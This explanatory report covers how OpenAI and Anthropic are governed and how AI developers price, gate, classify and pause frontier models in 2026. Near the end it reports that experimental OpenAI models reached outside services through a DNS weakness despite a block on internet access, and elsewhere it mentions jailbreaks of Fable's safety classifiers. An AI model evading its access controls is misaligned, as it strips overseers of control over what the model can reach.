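| | Who controls the company | What investors may earn | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit (2015) | A board that chooses its own successors | Nothing, as there are only donors | The board |
| Capped-profit company (2019) | The nonprofit's board | Up to 100 times their money, for the first investors | The nonprofit's board |
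| PBC (2025) | The Foundation, which appoints the directors | No limit | The PBC's board or the Foundation's safety committee |

The duty to ignore stockholders on safety questions is stricter than ordinary PBC law. Most PBC boards could lawfully refuse the $300 million safeguard in the earlier example because of its cost to stockholders. OpenAI's board could not give that reason, though it could argue that the company needed the $300 million to pursue its mission. A public authority can also enforce the conditions, whereas only stockholders can enforce an ordinary PBC's purpose.

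Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts that the new arrangement constrains OpenAI much. He said that Altman had selected the current board and that nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on that board. If the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

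Removing the cap cost the nonprofit most in the futures where AI is most profitable. Suppose the capped claims of investors and employees added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI came to be worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old rules. After the restructuring it held about 26% of the company, which would be worth $1.3 trillion (leaving aside extra shares it might receive if the share price rose more than tenfold). If OpenAI were worth only $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules, and its 26% would be worth $260 billion.

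OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, which critics saw as a sign of drift. Fried told Gioino that the removal was not very important. OpenAI's charter has described the mission without that word since 2018, so the loss of the profit cap is much better evidence of a change.

Danish foundations are an older example of charities that control businesses. They own many large companies, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that foundation-owned companies generally perform as well as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk. There is less evidence on the harm these companies do to others, but it is fairly favorable. However, few of them have had to raise tens of billions of dollars from outside investors to keep up with their competitors.

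### Anthropic's trust and its five kinds of shares

Anthropic, founded in 2021, created a separate trust in 2023 to choose some of its directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust is meant to help directors balance profit and public benefit when their decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose new trustees in consultation with the company.

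In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic told investors that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. So they could not stop a release themselves, but they could replace directors who refused to stop one.

The trust can lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats in early October, but one of the four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. If they split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break the tie.

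Before going public in November, Anthropic divided its stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | Together, 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
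| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders therefore choose the directors that the trust does not choose. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on a vote, their share of the vote is divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They lose that share once their joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

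Each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. If a delayed model cut the share price by 10%, a founder would lose about $2 billion. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this stock. After that, the founder would lose $400 million and the charities that received the stock would lose the rest. That should make a delay easier to accept, although a founder who cares about those charities may still count their losses. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. They are worth about $70 billion at the offering price, so the money available for good causes also depends on the share price.

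The founders' special share was meant to protect Anthropic from short-term shareholder pressure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026). It could help the founders withhold a profitable model, but it would protect them just as well if they decided to race because they thought their rivals were less careful, as a player in Tan's model might.

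### Who can overrule the trust

When Anthropic created the trust, it gave stockholders a way to bypass it. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who had advised the company explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would rise over time as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked.

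The terms remained hard to check. According to loops, the corporate charter in force in early October 2026 had no provision for overruling the trust, and converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any way of dissolving the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Mowshowitz concluded from the filing later that month that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic had planned to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). If Mowshowitz is right, the people whose decisions the trustees are supposed to check are also the best placed to overrule them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like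 a body for good governance than for AI safety. The trust's four members in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

Fried considers the power to overrule the trust a strength. He and Idan Reiter compare it with Ben & Jerry's, where independent directors could override the owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts followed, and Unilever lost $20–26 billion in market value over the next few months, though the refusal may not account for all of the loss. Unilever then gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand and later spun off its whole ice cream business.

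In Fried's view, OpenAI's directors made the same mistake in 2023 by using a power they could not defend. Trustees who know others can remove them should be more careful about which disputes they start. That caution may preserve the trust, but it also suggests that the trustees would give way if a safety measure were expensive enough. Fried says the arrangement is still untested, and two earlier cases are weak evidence of how it will turn out.

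### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned in the filing that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote. They can still sue over how directors carry out the company's duties as a public benefit corporation.

*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of the company's public benefit status. The shares nevertheless closed above the offering price on November 20, at $88.91, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Investors may have accepted that Anthropic would sometimes give up profit for safety, or doubted that it would ever give up much, and the share price is consistent with both.

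About 30% of Anthropic's IPO filing, or 69,800 words, describes risks. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that these are mostly risks to the company. The filing covers catastrophes, lost jobs and rogue agents as possible harms to Anthropic, but doesn't describe how the company's products might harm everyone else. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on harm to outsiders.

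Securities law explains much of this emphasis, because companies write these filings to warn potential investors. A PBC's periodic report on its public benefit would be a more natural place to estimate harm to others, but Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's disclosures there describe its efforts rather than their results. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in the filing and played down how much it would pay for safety. Investors who did not expect such costs have more reason to object when they arise.

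### xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now part of SpaceX), registered in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a form similar to a PBC. It had given up that status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its founding mission. The change drew little attention until 2025. This is the clearest case of a frontier developer dropping a legal commitment to the public, but the commitment had lasted little more than a year, and it is hard to say what xAI did differently afterward.

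Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams work inside ordinary corporations and never had such a commitment. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure after Google bought the company in 2014, but Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind therefore has no outside body that could choose its directors or halt a release against the wishes of its parent company, Alphabet.

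Anthropic differs from these companies mainly in its trust's right to choose most of the board and its directors' legal freedom to spend money on safety that will never benefit stockholders. Founders' control does not distinguish it. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle, and Google's two founders hold just over half of the votes at Alphabet. If any of these founders wanted to give up profit for safety, other shareholders could not easily outvote them.

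### Power that does not come from votes

Weiss, a legal scholar, is skeptical that special structures like those of OpenAI and Anthropic protect the public. Outsiders who hold formal control often lack the leverage to use it, because the company depends on other people for money, computing power and expertise. Even directors who care only about the public might give way if the company would otherwise fail. Directors also know less about the technology than the staff do, so they may misjudge a risk despite good intentions.

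Weiss also argues that capping profits can fail to change investors' behavior. A technology company may invest mainly to get early access to AI models or to sell computing power, and a cap on what its shares can earn does not limit either benefit. A cap can even make investors less patient. Suppose a cap limits an investor to $1 billion. Releasing a model now would bring the investor $900 million, while doing a year of safety work first would bring an even chance of $3 billion or nothing. Waiting is worth $1.5 billion on average without the cap but only $500 million with it, so the cap leads the investor to prefer releasing now. However, a cap would also reduce the prize for winning an AI race, which in Gan's model is a large part of why developers take risks.

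OpenAI's investors had this kind of informal power in 2025. The Japanese investor SoftBank could put pressure on OpenAI without needing a seat on the nonprofit's board, because it could cut its planned investment by at least $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

Anthropic's suppliers are in a similar position. Google and Amazon hold mainly nonvoting shares, but Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises investors to ask whether the power to pause a release would remain after a missed revenue target. The risk from Google's funding alone has since shrunk. Zinner reports that after Google bought about $10 billion of stock in November, only $10 billion of the conditional funding remained,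 compared with the roughly $250 billion that Anthropic had in cash.

Anthropic's own spending commitments are a stronger pressure. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, about 12 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The company is growing fast enough that it may pay this easily, but a long pause would make that much harder. The chipmaker Broadcom can also lend Anthropic $42 billion toward its chip rent at 9% interest, which compounds instead of falling due in cash. If Anthropic borrowed it all at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Directors chosen by the trust would have to consider such debts before withholding a model, even though lenders have no vote.

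Weiss concludes that policymakers should look at who actually holds power in a company before relying on its structure to protect the public. Special structures may also do harm if they drive away the money and staff that responsible development needs. The evidence for informal power is strong at OpenAI because the board's defeat in 2023 was public. At Anthropic, informal power is still only a possibility, since the trust and the company's financiers have not been in open conflict.

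### Whether the missions drifted

Critics see a steady retreat from the companies' founding promises. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter about Anthropic's public offering, accuses the company of racing to build AI that the company itself calls dangerous while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Its signatories include Oliver Hart, the economist who argued alongside Zingales that companies should serve shareholders' ethical concerns as well as their wealth; Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to prevent superintelligence; and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for urging faster AI development. Signatories with such different views probably agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved but disagree about what it should do instead.

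The companies reply that a developer needs enormous capital to stay at the frontier, and that only a developer at the frontier can influence how the technology turns out. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI anticipated that it would need "substantial resources". The argument has some force. A nonprofit with $130 million in donations could not have trained today's models, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that one laboratory's caution achieves little if its competitors rush ahead.

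Soares answers in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that a company that builds superintelligence because it expects to be safer than its rivals takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. The companies' reply could also justify giving up each remaining safeguard in turn, because the next model will need more money than the last.

OpenAI's treatment of investors fits the definition of mission drift well, since it started with no investors, then limited their returns, and later removed the limit. But the safety rules in its 2025 agreement were more specific than anything in the 2019 structure. They gave a committee explicit power to halt releases and required directors to ignore stockholders on safety questions. Anthropic's record is also mixed. The trust gained the right to choose a majority of the board, as the company had promised in 2023,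 but the founders then acquired a controlling vote on most other matters.

OpenAI loosened its limits on profit when it needed outside money, and it accepted stricter safety terms when public officials could have blocked its plans. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it set up its trust while raising money in 2023, when no law required it to.

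## What AI companies charge and whom they admit

A company's trustees and safety committees protect outsiders only if they change what it sells, to whom and on what terms. So far, AI companies have done much more to restrict access to their models than to charge for risk. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offered some of their strongest models only to selected customers. The best evidence on prices comes from Anthropic, and it shows no sign of a charge for risk.

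### One model, two names and one price

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names. The public can buy Claude Fable, which has extra safeguards that block certain work in cybersecurity and biology. Vetted customers can buy Claude Mythos, which has some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model.

Anthropic has always charged the same price for Fable as for Mythos. From June 2026, it charged $10 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $50 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). It cut both prices by 20% in November with version 5.2, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

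The model presumably costs about the same to run under either name, so the two prices should differ if Anthropic charged for expected harm. Mythos will do more dangerous work, but its customers are less likely to misuse it. These differences could cancel out, but they would have had to do so exactly in versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 to produce equal prices.

Both prices could still include the same hidden charge. Anthropic's $8 price for input could include the charge of $1 per million tokens from the earlier example, but not the $100 charge for a more likely catastrophe.

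Price changes are also hard to explain by risk. In April, Anthropic offered an early version, Mythos Preview, to selected organizations for $25 and $125. In June, those customers could switch to Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases, for 60% less. If expected harm had made up much of the April price, that harm would have had to fall steeply in two months, even though the customers were the same and the new model was generally at least as capable.

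| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | $25 | $125 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) | $8 | $40 |
| The same, in a faster mode | $16 | $80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (November) | $4 | $20 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (November) | $10 | $50 |
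| Meta's Muse Wonder (November) | $4 | $20 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that prices reflect danger. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described it as "our most capable cyber model yet", but it costs half as much as Fable 5.2.

### What the prices seem to follow

Anthropic's prices vary with the computing a customer uses. The faster mode costs twice as much. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8 for text that Fable 5.2 has already processed, because it can reuse most of the work, even though that text is not 40 times less dangerous. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* attributed Fable 5's high price to the company's infrastructure costs, including a data center lease at $1.25 billion a month.

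Competition also seems to affect prices. Just before the November cut, Fable 5.1 cost the same per token as GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.2 then undercut it by 20%. Opus 5.5 costs the same as Muse Wonder. In September, Anthropic had kept its basic price but cut the price of reused text by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimated that typical users would pay 25% less overall and presented the change as a response to customer feedback.

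A charge per token would also track a model's capabilities poorly. On a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at one setting, while Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 at its highest setting for a nearly identical score. Given their prices, Opus must have used roughly two to four times as many tokens, so a surcharge of $1 per million tokens would have added roughly two to four times as much to an Opus customer's bill.

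Anthropic's pricing comes closest to the Pigouvian principle where it subsidizes defenders. Finding and fixing a flaw in widely used software protects people who take no part in the sale, so the principle implies a price below the cost of supply. Anthropic committed $100 million in free usage to the first group of Mythos customers and others who joined later, which would be $500,000 each if divided equally among 200 organizations. In August it announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*), and in October it began offering free security scans to open-source projects. These subsidies also introduce potential customers to Anthropic's products, so concern for outsiders may not be its only motive.

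Some of Anthropic's limits are unrelated to danger. Customers on the $20-a-month Pro plan must pay extra to use Fable, while the $100 Max plan includes it for up to half of the weekly allowance, according to Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it was restricting subscribers' use because demand was hard to predict and capacity was limited. A company short of computing power loses less revenue when it turns a customer away, because it can sell the same capacity to someone else.

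### What Fable will not do for the public

Fable screens requests with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. When one of them flags a request, an older and weaker model answers it instead, and the customer is told so. For Fable 5, the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers cover three areas:

- **Cybersecurity.** They block work on exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and other steps in an attack, such as moving from one hacked computer to the next.
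- **Biology and chemistry.** Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5 it diverted most requests in both subjects, partly because it worried that well-funded groups might use the model for dangerous research.
- **Distillation.** This means using one model's answers to train another. A competitor could copy Fable's abilities this way and release them without safeguards.

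Blocking distillation also protects Anthropic's revenue, so it would make sense even for a company that cared only about profit. The biology rule is better evidence of concern for outsiders, because it makes the product worse for many paying customers. But Anthropic made the rule so broad partly for commercial reasons. It wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, and narrower safeguards would have taken longer to build.

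Anthropic also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, as does any developer that runs its own staged release. In early June, Anthropic said it would not release models of this class to the public because it lacked sufficient safeguards, CyberScoop reported. It released Fable 5 on June 9. It had invited outsiders to attack the classifiers for more than 1,000 hours, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test.

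### Project Glasswing and the verification programs

In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organizations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted a leaked draft in which the company warned that such models could exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Glasswing's first members included Apple, Microsoft and Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors.

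Anthropic's Project Glasswing cybersecurity program began with about 50 organizations. In June, Anthropic added 150 more from over 15 countries, including companies in power, water, health care and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). All the new members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

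Smaller security teams had a separate scheme that relaxed the safeguards on weaker models. In October, Anthropic reorganized the scheme into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Glasswing members moved to the highest tier. The table uses the rules in force in December, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Most users per organization | Target time for a decision |
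|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analyzing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized attacks that test a system's security, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and flight controls | Organizations | 25 | None |

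An individual must show government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small security-testing company without recognized credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and evidence of recent work. Companies in the two higher tiers must also run background checks and use devices they control. Even in the highest tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, physical damage, and mass destruction of data.

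Anthropic may turn down applicants whose identity it cannot confirm, or who are in a country where the authorities might force them to hand over access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Applicants it turns down can still use the public models to review code, patch known problems and look for flaws in their own software.

The limits of 75 and 25 users are quotas, which Weitzman's rule favors when danger rises steeply with use. Anthropic does not sell a 76th place at a higher price. If an organization on the company's developer platform exceeds its limit, all its teams there lose the special access until it complies. A similar program offers Mythos to life scientists.

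OpenAI also gives unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in October to selected cybersecurity defenders through a program called Fairwind, and access was still limited on November 9. Three competitors adopted similar restrictions within about seven months. That fits the argument that refusing dangerous requests costs a developer little, although shared pressure from the US government may also have contributed.

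Developers use gated access to sell these models as well as to restrict them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that developers now help decide which security companies can use the most advanced tools. A company left out may lose business to one that gets in, so vetting gives the developer power over its customers. The October tiers reduced this problem by opening Mythos to individuals and small companies, but a security company still needs separate approval for each service it sells. By December, Anthropic was not accepting applications for products that let the buyer give Mythos instructions directly.

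### Limits that the US government requested or imposed

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview in April, before the government began vetting such releases. The restrictions of June 2026 are weaker evidence of what developers do voluntarily, because early that month President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described developers' participation as voluntary.

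On June 12, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic cut off all customers' access to both models to comply with a government order, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). A jailbreak of Fable prompted the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the order had a factual basis.

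Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders while Fable 5 stayed offline, according to Constantin's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (2026). The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of a few known customers more than software that screened everyone. Fable returned by July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

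On June 26, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers the administration had approved. The company said that Sol did not cross its own risk threshold and that government approval of customers should not become the long-term default. It also said that uncertainty about the model's abilities justified a gradual release, so it might have delayed full release even without the request, though probably with different customers.

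| Restriction | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview only for Glasswing members, from April | Anthropic |
| Classifiers in Fable 5, from June 9 | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone, from June 12 | Anthropic, to comply with a US government order |
| GPT-5.6 Sol only for about 20 customers, from June 26 | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Defense and Red Team tiers, from October | Anthropic |
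| Specialized tier, from October | Anthropic, reviewing applicants together with the government |
| Gemini 4 Carbon first for selected defenders, from October | Google |

Two people told CNBC that by July the government was approving the customer lists for both Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI program. The White House said that participation was voluntary, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). If CNBC's sources are right, access to these programs no longer reflects only the developers' own choices, even though the developers started them.

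The June order may also discourage developers from being open about their models' dangers. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had alarmed officials in April by telling them, in effect, that Mythos was a cyber weapon. Other Trump allies also blamed the company for the extra scrutiny. A developer that expects a frank warning to get its product banned has a financial reason to say less. However, the government restricted OpenAI too, so staying quiet might not have spared Anthropic.

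### What the restrictions cost

Fable's classifiers also catch harmless requests. At launch, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards interfering with unrelated tasks. Fable customers therefore pay the same price as Mythos customers for a slightly worse product.

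Customers lose less when a flagged request is sent to a weaker model than when it is refused. In the earlier screening example, harmless use was worth $10 billion to customers beyond what they paid. If a screen refused 5% of it by mistake, they would lose $500 million. If a weaker model answered those requests and delivered four-fifths of the value, they would lose $100 million. Customers may still resent the substitution. When Fable 5 returned in July, paddo recalls, many users insisted that Anthropic had made it less intelligent. An outside test found that the model was unchanged but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

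Business customers objected more strongly to losing privacy. To detect attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic began keeping all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, including traffic from companies whose data it had not previously stored. It promised to use the data only for safety. After customers pushed back, Anthropic announced an alternative in September called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Eligible customers will be able to keep the records in cloud storage they control. By December, the system was not yet generally available, though some organizations had exemptions in the meantime.

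The dispute over data shows how customers can press a developer to change a safeguard. Most customers gain almost nothing personally when Anthropic catches someone else's attack, but each loses some privacy to the monitoring. Outsiders lose from the change only if the new system detects fewer attacks than the old one did, in which case the company will have given up some of their protection to keep its customers.

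It is hard to tell how many customers left because of these restrictions, since the companies also lost sales for reasons they did not choose, including Fable's absence from the market for nearly three weeks in June. Anthropic's private valuation was $965 billion around the time of Fable's launch, and its market value was much higher when it went public in November. The safeguards evidently did not stop the company from growing, but it might have grown faster without them.

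### Attackers who went elsewhere

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. This is direct evidence of leakage, but the amount is unknown because nobody knows how many of these attackers would have used Fable or GPT-6 if those models had helped them, or how many others gave up after a refusal.

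Open models may push leakage close to 100% for ordinary hacking, but refusals still reduce harm if those models are less dangerous. The agency said the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of known attacks, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This suggests the weaker models were not giving attackers the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

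Resold access is a different problem, because the buyer gets the developer's own model without being vetted. The safeguards still apply if the account is an ordinary one, but a stolen Mythos account would be worse because it lacks some of them. VKTR mentions reports that an unauthorized group reached an Anthropic model within days of its launch. Much of the verification program is meant to prevent this. For example, Anthropic made API keys expire after seven days in the Defense tier and planned to ban them there from December 15. An API key is a password that software uses to reach a model, and anyone who copies it can use it too.

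Leakage can also happen within a single company. When Fable's classifier blocks an attacker, a weaker model answers instead. According to paddo, every attack that succeeded in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 succeeded against that weaker model. This is better than letting the attack succeed with Fable, but refusing to answer would have been safer.

### Whether defenders used their head start

Anthropic expects other developers to catch up. It warned in June that "cheap, fast AI models with powerful cyber capabilities are around the corner", as IDM reported. On this view, gated access can be worthwhile even if leakage eventually reaches 100%, because it gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get an equally good model. The benefit depends on how much they repair in that time.

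Glasswing's members and partners quickly found flaws, including more than 10,000 serious ones by June, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). By October, the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

Repairs seem to have been much slower. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, could find only 217 flaws that had been fixed after seven months. His count probably misses many repairs, since companies often fix their software without announcing it. But even if the true number were 100 times as large, about five out of six of the verified flaws would still be unfixed.

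Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Attackers can still use a flaw that has been found but not repaired, and a list of such flaws would be valuable to steal. Publishing a repair also reveals the flaw to anyone who studies the repair. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in only 31 minutes. Once attackers have a similar model, organizations that normally take weeks to install updates will be in danger almost as soon as a repair is published.

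Defenders might therefore gain more from help with repairs than from a longer period of exclusive access. Claude Security, which used the publicly available Opus 4.8, helped customers patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. That is almost ten times Garrity's count for Glasswing, although the two counts used different methods and its customers' flaws may have been easier to fix. Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security in August.

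The case for gated access may be stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Hackers can do a lot of damage with mediocre tools because so many computers are badly protected. Someone trying to make a dangerous virus might fail without help from the best available model, so refusing them access would be more likely to stop the attempt than to move it elsewhere. But defenders in biology would need a longer head start, because a new vaccine usually takes much longer to develop than a software fix, which can take days.

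## Models that companies delayed or withheld

A developer can go further than gated access by withholding a model from everyone for a time or delaying its training. This usually costs more than refusing a few dangerous requests, because the developer goes without its newest product while its rivals carry on.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote text, but released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full one. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It released two larger versions over the following months while outside researchers studied possible misuse, then released the full model in November. The process resembled the beta testing that Guerreiro and colleagues describe, except that OpenAI judged the results itself.

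The nine-month delay cost OpenAI little revenue, since it did not yet sell access to its models. It also gave the public little protection, because in August two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay can't explain the lack of such evidence after August, when anyone could download the copy, so GPT-2 was probably less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

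Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and quickly became the best-known AI company. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The delay may have postponed the rush to sell chatbots by a few months, but it also left the early market to OpenAI.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI held back its own work four times between August and October 2026.

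| Announced or reported | What OpenAI held back | Reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August | Some internal work on a model called Astra, and its wider release | Astra's skill at hacking | Release in September as GPT-6 Astra |
| August 18 | Some training of its latest models | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities | Training resumed before the next pause |
| Late September | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | A model got around a block on internet access | Work resumed on October 1, after 11 days |
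| September 28 | GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Worse results than its predecessor on two safety tests | OpenAI shelved it and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

The Astra delay is the clearest case of OpenAI protecting outsiders. The company had found the model significantly better at cybersecurity tasks and wanted stricter safeguards first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as "Critical", the first of the company's models to reach that category. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Most of those systems belong to people outside OpenAI. The company released Astra later that month, less than two months after announcing the delay.

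OpenAI's August 18 pause applied to training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

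The late September pause went further because it covered internal deployment. OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models internally and paused their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It resumed after tightening security and cutting frontier training off from the internet, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that experimental models had reached outside services through a weakness in DNS, the system that matches website names to numerical addresses.

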